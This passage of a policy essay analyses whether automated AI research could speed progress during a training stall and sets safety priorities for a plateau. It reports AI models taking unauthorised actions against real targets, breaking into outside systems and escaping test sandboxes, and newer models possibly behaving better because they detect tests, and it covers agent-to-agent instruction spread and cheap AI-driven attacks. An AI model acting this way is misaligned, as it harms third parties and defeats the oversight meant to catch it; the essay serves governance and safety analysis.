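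In medicine, physical work can take up an even larger share of the time. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, three for design and laboratory work and seven for trials in patients. If AI made the first stage ten times as fast, the drug would still take 7.3 years. More copies could propose more drugs, but each drug would need its own patients and trials.

AI could help more by choosing better experiments. If better analysis raised the share of drugs entering trials that work from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many useful drugs. But it would take years of trials to find out whether the AI had chosen better.

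## Test the case for AI research itself

AI research experiments run on chips, so they don't require following patients for years as medical trials can, and their results can improve the model that helped produce them. Suppose copies of a fixed model find a method that halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. A developer could then train a stronger model without a larger run, and estimates that assume the model stays fixed would be too low.

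This could not happen under versions (a) to (c) of the stall, but it could under a cap on the size of training runs, and the gains could be large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that software improvements double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. At that pace, a training run started 15 months from now would match a run ten times its size that used today's methods.

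### What agents already do in the laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that agents finished an estimated 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs and serves models.

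The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. Researchers at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Part of the increase came from a shift to more expensive models, so the 62 percent figure doesn't measure how much more work the agents did.

The success rates are rough. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, explains that an AI agent classified the outcomes and that OpenAI excluded uncertain ones. If, for example, 40 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 28 of the other 60, the reported rate would be 47 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 28 to 68 percent. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. It also warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March could come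 partly from easier assignments, or could understate progress if the assignments got harder.

People still directed much of the work. From January to July, a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people decided which ideas to pursue.

Agents can finish more tasks without speeding up research as a whole, so METR tried to measure the pace of progress. A small team spent 11 weeks interviewing Anthropic staff and examining internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

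Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

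According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of it. On the central estimate, AI would then have added about 70 percent to the earlier pace. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The models also kept improving while METR measured their effect. With a fixed model, AI's help would probably stay near its present level until research produced a better model.

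### Why a hundred times the researchers may not mean a hundred times the progress

Economists often describe research with the equation

dA/dt ∝ R^λ × A^φ

Here R is research effort, A is the stock of ideas, and dA/dt is how fast that stock grows. In AI, one can measure A by training efficiency. If A doubles, a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power to train.

The exponent λ shows how much researchers duplicate each other's work. At a λ of 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is below 1 when some researchers find the same things or wait for each other's results. A hundredfold rise in research effort makes progress 10 times as fast at a λ of 0.5, but only 2.5 times as fast at 0.2. Copies of one model may have a low λ because they tend to come up with similar ideas.

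By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, total effort would be 4.1 times the human effort alone. With a λ of 0.5, that would roughly double the pace of progress.

The other exponent, φ, measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a constant research effort produces constant percentage growth. If it is 0, the same effort adds the same amount each year, so percentage growth falls as the stock of ideas gets larger. If it is negative, even the amount added each year shrinks, because researchers have already found the easier ideas.

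Suppose a company uses copies of a fixed model to multiply its research effort by 100, then holds effort at that level, with λ at 0.5 and φ at 0. If efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, the first tenfold gain takes about six months instead of 15. By then, percentage growth has fallen back to its old rate, and it keeps falling, so the next tenfold gain takes almost five years. Under these assumptions, adding copies speeds up progress only temporarily unless research effort keeps growing.

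### When research produces better researchers

Better models could provide that increase. Chan and colleagues analyse what happens if AI does all the research and its effective workforce grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R in the equation gives

percentage growth of A ∝ A^(λ + φ − 1)

Progress accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1 and slows if it is less. Each case in the table starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months and excludes any initial jump from adding copies.

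| λ | φ | Length of the first doubling | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 months | 18 months | 51 months |
| 1 | 0 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 22.5 months |
| 1.4 | −0.01 | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 14 months |

The last row uses Chan and colleagues' averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI research. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as today.

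That forecast depends on weakly supported numbers. Chan and colleagues summarise them as a ratio, *r* = λ ÷ (1 − φ), which has to exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals extend below 1, and one runs from 0.38 to 2.7. A λ of 1.4 is also surprisingly high, because it would mean that a hundred times as many researchers make progress about 630 times as fast. The estimate may include gains from more computing power over the same years.

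Training also takes time, three months or more for some frontier runs. In the last row of the table, however, A doubles in less than three months from the third doubling onwards, and in two weeks by the ninth. A company can't put each new discovery into a new model at that speed unless it also makes training much shorter. It could instead keep improving the same model through post-training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much improvement that would allow.

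The equation also treats a better model as if it were just more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates the two. In its model, greater efficiency lets the same chips do more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because research needs all its tasks done, that remaining share limits overall progress.

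This distinction matters for a fixed model because its copies can become cheaper to run without learning the tasks they fail at. If people still do a fifth of every project at their old pace, projects can go at most five times as fast, which is the same kind of limit that physical work sets in other sciences. Capability gains can remove this limit, but a company gets them only by changing the model. The feedback therefore has to begin with people and copies working together, and it can become fully automatic only if the models they produce learn to do the tasks that still need people.

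### Are experiments the real limit?

Researchers usually have to test their ideas for training models, and the tests take chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments, and a realistic test takes 10,000 chips for a month. It can run ten such tests a month whether it employs a thousand researchers or a million. More researchers could help by choosing better tests, but at some point they would mostly be waiting for chips.

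How much this limits progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first estimate from data on AI companies and got opposite results from two models. In their baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. Their alternative model accounts for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments. In that model the elasticity is close to zero, so extra labour achieves almost nothing without more compute.

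The table shows how much this matters if the number of researchers rises a hundredfold and the number of chips for experiments stays the same. The calculations use a λ of 0.5 and treat labour and compute as equally important at the start.

| Elasticity between labour and compute | Rise in effective research effort | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | none | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
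| 1 | 10 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 5.5 times |

Whitfill and Wu had little data, particularly on wages and on how much compute companies use for research. Chan and colleagues still considered the evidence mixed in September 2026. They say it isn't known whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs in some cases and could get better at it. In some situations, AI can also predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work, so researchers would run fewer experiments that fail.

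Some newer, indirect evidence suggests that labour still matters. EconoTimes reports that, in response to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher would have given up 30 percent of the team's computing power to keep frontier coding agents. That would be a bad trade if experiments were the only limit. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But neither result shows what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August and notes that its available compute had also grown a great deal.

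A halt to larger runs could loosen this limit. If the largest training runs stop growing, a realistic test stops needing more compute, while companies may keep buying chips. If the company in the example increased its chips 3.4-fold in a year, the recent pace of growth in inference capacity, it could then run 34 tests a month. Even with an elasticity near zero, research could keep growing, but only as fast as the company added chips. If it stopped buying them, extra copies would make little difference.

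### Copies and experiments use the same chips

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training as separate inputs, any of which can become scarce. A developer has to divide its chips among the three. The estimates of millions of copies assume that all the inference chips are available to run copies, so the copies' experiments would need other chips.

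Suppose a company has 100 chips to divide between running copies and running experiments, and its research output is the square root of the product of the two numbers of chips. An even split gives an output of 50. With 90 chips for copies and 10 for experiments, output falls to 30, and with all 100 for copies it falls to zero. The best split depends on how easily copies can replace experiments, but a company that used every chip for copies would have no way to test what the copies proposed.

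Ending large runs would release some chips for both uses. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that the company would quickly put them to work. New security restrictions cut the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59 percent in a week, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85 percent of the decline. A stall in one kind of training would therefore probably increase other research, unless the limits covered that research too.

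### Progress that depended on larger runs

The 4.5-month doubling time comes from years when companies were also scaling up their training runs, and some methods help more in large runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves performance greatly at high levels of training compute but relatively little at low levels.

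This can make progress in algorithms look faster than it was. Suppose a new design cuts the computing power needed for a small run to a half, and for a large run to a fifth. As a company moves from small to large runs, the measured saving rises from twofold to fivefold, even though the design hasn't changed. If run sizes stop growing, that source of progress stops too. Developers keep the fivefold saving but don't get the larger one they might have found with a bigger run. They also can't discover methods that only work beyond the present size.

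The small training runs by Patel and Han suggest a slower pace. If the gains they measured from better data and better recipes multiply, the computing power needed fell about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, which means efficiency doubled every 13 months. At that rate, it would be nearly four years before a run of unchanged size could match one ten times as large today. Scale may explain part of the difference between 13 months and 4.5 months, but there are other possible causes. Patel and Han used public recipes, while the leading companies keep their best methods secret, and small models on easy benchmarks may miss important improvements.

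For the same reason, the estimates of *r* are probably too high for a stall. Chan and colleagues say that *r* would be lower than historical data suggest if compute grows slowly or not at all. But *r* could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out post-training and better tools, and because a stronger model may have ideas that no number of weaker ones would have.

### If larger runs stop and research goes on

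People who expect rapid feedback would expect such a plateau to be short. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, less than a year away. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck could appear. His extrapolation assumes that companies keep scaling, but Chan and colleagues' calculation holds computing power roughly constant. If that calculation is right, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, even if no company trained a larger model.

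Sceptics expect full automation to take much longer. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the tasks agents complete inside OpenAI and Google with projections based on benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. The length of tasks AI can complete on METR's benchmark has recently doubled about every three months, so a 33-fold gap means a delay of about 15 months if AI's performance on real research improves equally fast. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer.

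If the sceptics are right about automation and experiments are also hard to replace, a cap on training runs would slow progress considerably. Researchers would keep finding better methods with AI's help, but the pace would depend on how many people and chips they had. Even the slow estimate from small runs implies that a run of today's size might still match one ten times larger within a few years. That would take longer if new ideas became harder to find and companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

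With the weights permanently frozen, copies could still discover better training methods, but nobody could use those methods on the model. The copies could improve the software that serves the model, which would allow more copies to run, all with the same abilities. Under version (b), developers could also apply new post-training methods, so the feedback could continue for as long as the existing base model had room to improve.

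The two sides' predictions would start to differ noticeably after a few generations of equal-sized training runs. If Chan and colleagues' central estimates hold and AI can do all the research, each doubling of efficiency should take about a quarter less time than the last. Each doubling should instead take longer than the last if duplicated work and scarce experiments dominate, even with many more copies working.

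## Set safety and governance priorities for a plateau with mass deployment

Much of AI safety policy assumes that the next model will be stronger than the last and may have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted. If abilities stopped rising, that danger would shrink. But the harm from existing models would keep growing as more copies were used, so governments would have to focus more on how people use models and less on how developers train them.

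### Which risks fall and which grow

A plateau would bring fewer surprises because no successor model would arrive with new abilities. By contrast, in August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety rules, according to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. During a plateau, testers could also study one set of weights for years, whereas today a stronger model may replace it before they finish.

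A better harness can still uncover abilities that nobody had noticed in a model whose weights are frozen. Anthropic expects the software that attackers build around a model to become a better sign of how dangerous they are than the techniques they ask the model for. It cites an espionage campaign it disrupted in November 2025, in which such software linked the stages of an attack.

Other risks grow with the number of copies. Suppose a model takes a seriously harmful action on its own once in a million working days. A hundred thousand copies would do this about once every ten days, and 50 million would do it 50 times a day. If use grew 3.4-fold a year, as inference capacity recently has, developers would have to cut the rate per copy by about 70 percent every year to keep the total number of harmful actions from rising.

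Present models sometimes take such actions. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation against real targets during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models. Anthropic found that the model kept its initial belief that it was in a simulation even after it encountered evidence to the contrary (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The institute reported that no harm resulted. But when it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was real, the behaviour was no less common. The model was running without its normal cyber safeguards (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*), so the test can't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

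Copies of one model can also fail together. If 1,000 hospitals used 1,000 different systems, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year, about ten hospitals would have a failure each year. If they all used the same model, and the 1 percent chance came from a flaw in that model, the average would still be ten a year. But most years would have no failures, and about once a century all 1,000 hospitals would have one at the same time, with nowhere to send their patients.

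Interactions among agents can become dangerous at a certain scale even if no agent changes. OpenAI has shown in simulations that a malicious instruction can spread from agent to agent, because each agent that follows it also repeats it to others. The company observed no effects outside its simulations, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese press report. Suppose each compromised agent messages 20 others, and 4 percent of those agents follow the instruction. Each case then leads to 0.8 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. If firms connect their agents more closely, so that each compromised agent messages 40 others, each case leads to 1.6 new ones on average, and a single initial case leads to about 110 new cases in the tenth round.

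Firms also come to depend on a model once they have reorganised around it. A payroll office that has laid off most of its clerks can't easily pay people by hand when the provider has an outage. Job losses could also build up as more firms adopt the model, although employment studies have so far found no widespread displacement.

### Cheaper attacks with known methods

The best evidence that a known ability does more harm when it gets cheaper comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In November 2026, the agency reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using harnesses designed for security testing, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that a typical attacker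 already had everything the agents' tools offered. The agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. The NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it saw.

By lowering the cost of each attempt, an AI agent can make a crime profitable even if it is no more skilled than a person. Suppose one attempted attack in a thousand succeeds and brings in $20,000. If each attempt takes $500 of a person's time, a success costs $500,000 and the attacker loses money. If an agent makes each attempt for $5, a success costs $5,000 and attacking everyone is profitable.

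Attackers often don't need the newest models either. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, said older open models such as DeepSeek work well enough for many of the dozens of groups the company tracks (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

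The NCSC's account doesn't prove that price alone caused the rise. Open models also improved during 2026, and victims may have become more likely to report attacks. In early November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The agency also warned in December, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that the progress of frontier models changes the risks for every organisation. A plateau would therefore remove the danger from new abilities while attacks that use existing ones continued to spread.

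People who respond to attacks are also in short supply. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some security companies have been turning clients away because they can't keep up. These companies blame AI, though others in the industry disagree.

### Why harms can arrive before benefits

The economist Charles Jones, who helped develop the weak-link model of growth, has argued that weak links delay AI's benefits but not necessarily its harms. A hospital that wants to use AI to treat more patients needs compatible records, trained staff, legal approval and enough nurses. If any of these is missing, the gain is small, whereas an attacker needs to find only one unprotected computer to shut the hospital down.

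Defenders are also at a disadvantage because they must keep their systems running while they protect them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A defensive agent that breaks a customer's database causes the damage it was supposed to prevent, whereas an attacker loses nothing by breaking it.

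Jones's point holds best for harm that people can do entirely by computer. Other crimes have their own weak links. For example, a thief still has to turn stolen data into money, and a terrorist building a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill. On a plateau, governments could get lasting protection by making those steps harder, since criminals would have no stronger model to help them get around the obstacles.

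### From training thresholds to rules on use

Several laws apply mainly to models whose training took more than a set amount of computing power. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 poses systemic risk. These thresholds help regulators identify powerful new models, but they don't distinguish between a model with a thousand copies and one with 50 million. They would also become less reliable if research continued, because better methods would let a developer use well under 10^26 operations to match a model that takes that many today.

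A rule on large-scale use could instead depend on how many agents a company runs and what they can do. A company with more than 10,000 agents that can make payments or change other people's systems might have to prove that it can stop them all quickly and undo their recent actions. Stopping them seems feasible, since OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

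OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes security duties for developers, companies that host models, firms that offer AI products, and users. Duties for hosts would be especially useful during a plateau, because hosts can see who is running thousands of sessions and could cut off illegal resellers. OpenAI also benefits if others share the responsibility.

Agents could also carry a credential that names the company responsible for them. A website could check it the way a browser checks a site's security certificate, and give less access to agents without one. Criminals wouldn't identify themselves, but the credential would make it easy to contact a firm whose agent misbehaved by accident.

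Incident reports become more valuable when a model stops changing. If one hospital finds that the model confuses two drugs, every other hospital that uses it can add a check, and the warning stays useful for as long as the model is in use. At present, a report may describe a model that most customers have already replaced.

If developers can still fine-tune the model, they can fix a flaw in every copy at once, but a bad update could also break every copy at once. Updates to ordinary software carry the same risk. Johnson reports that in November US policymakers were dealing with outages that appear to come partly from widespread patching of flaws AI had found. Regulators could require developers to support a model for a fixed number of years and to try each update on a small share of customers first. If the weights were permanently frozen, developers could still change filters and permissions.

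Liability rules encourage firms to check AI's work. Courts could apply these rules more easily to a fixed model, because they could ask whether a flaw was already publicly known when the firm deployed it. The most useful labour policy may be to subsidise junior posts in fields such as medicine and software, because firms will later need the people who learn the work there to check what AI produces.

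### Models that nobody can recall

None of these measures works well once people have downloaded a model's weights. The developer can't withdraw the copies, repair them or see what they do, and users can remove the safeguards with further training. Anyone testing a model before its release therefore has to assume that the safeguards will be gone.

In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of downloadable Chinese AI models. According to The Record, their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs warn that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

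Those recommendations would reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers but do little about misuse. Rules for federal contracts don't affect criminals, and nobody can withdraw an open model after its release, whether it is American or Chinese. To limit the harm from weights that are already public, governments mostly have to protect the likely targets.

A halt by the leading companies would also let open models catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers continued to advance and publish their weights, anyone could download models with today's frontier abilities within about a year. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders have better AI than most attackers, but a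 plateau at the leading companies would not preserve that advantage.

### What laws and bills cover

As of early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law. The table describes them, based on the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), and adds California's SB 53 for comparison.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main provisions that affect deployment |
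|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Developers publish safety information when they release a model and report serious incidents |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Federal bill | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |

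All three federal proposals would let the government block dangerous models, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also recommends. But they focus on developers and the decision to release a model. None of the provisions Transformer describes would limit how many copies a firm can run, require agents to identify themselves or make firms prepare for an outage. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would matter most on a plateau, because it would keep applying long after release. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating use. It has separate rules for high-risk purposes such as hiring, though some of these rules have not yet taken effect.

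### The pauses of 2026

The leading companies have already briefly paused some of their work. In August, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. It also shifted resources to safety, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic then disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

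OpenAI halted training again on 20 September, after an agent in a test environment gained limited access to the internet. Its monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company did not resume training or evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The incidents showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain such models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

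北京商报 reports that ChatGPT and OpenAI's services for other companies kept running throughout the September training halt. Such a pause does not directly address the risks from copies already in use.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company did this to improve security and alignment, not in response to an incident. It has also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on stronger models.

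The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how long these steps would delay AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the later run can start with better methods. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up for every new model, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures come from a model in which AI quickly speeds up its own development, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as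 high.

### A public plateau can hide private progress

Anthropic's researchers continue to work on new models during its release pause, so the company's internal models could improve while customers keep the existing public ones. OpenAI's October results in mathematics also came from a model that the public couldn't use. A regulator who watched only releases might conclude that AI progress had plateaued while a company was using increasingly strong models to design their successors.

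To find out whether progress has stopped, a regulator needs information about training runs and how companies use models internally. SB 53 provides some of this information by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Amodei wants a law that puts independent evaluators inside companies, with roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators could notice if a company that had stopped releasing models was still improving them.

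### Does a plateau buy time or entrench flawed systems?

A plateau could give safety researchers and defenders time to catch up. While models keep improving, each new one finds software flaws that the last one missed. A fixed model can find only a limited set of flaws in existing software, so defenders who ran it first could repair many of them before attackers found them. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the brush. Even with a fixed model, new code would keep adding flaws, and some owners would never patch the old ones.

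Lifland, though, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. If Lifland is right about the time needed, a halt of a few months would give researchers a useful start but not enough time to solve the problem.

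The more pessimistic view is that society would spend those years building flawed models into everything. In the UK institute's replays, newer Claude models took harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 did. If that trend is real, freezing the weights too early would preserve a problem the next model might have reduced. But the newer models' outputs also mentioned being tested more often, so they may have behaved better only because they detected the test. Either way, replacing a model gets more expensive as more firms reorganise around it.

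The two views lead to different priorities, ranked here from most to least urgent.

| Rank | If a plateau mainly buys time | If a plateau mainly entrenches flawed systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that internal models have also stopped advancing | Make sure people can stop agents and undo their actions |
| 2 | Repair the software flaws that existing models can find | Require incident reports and safety updates |
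| 3 | Study the fixed models and develop better alignment methods | Keep firms able to switch to another model or to people |
| 4 | Collect incident reports to guide that research | Identify agents and make companies liable for harm |
| 5 | Use the slower pace to help displaced workers | Fund junior posts so that enough people can check AI's work |

The left-hand column is the better guide if developers may retrain deployed models to make them safer, because they can then correct many flaws as they find them. If the weights are permanently frozen, the right-hand column matters more. Governments that don't know which kind of stall to expect should start by repairing vulnerable software and requiring incident reports, because attacks are already increasing and both measures would also help if progress resumed.
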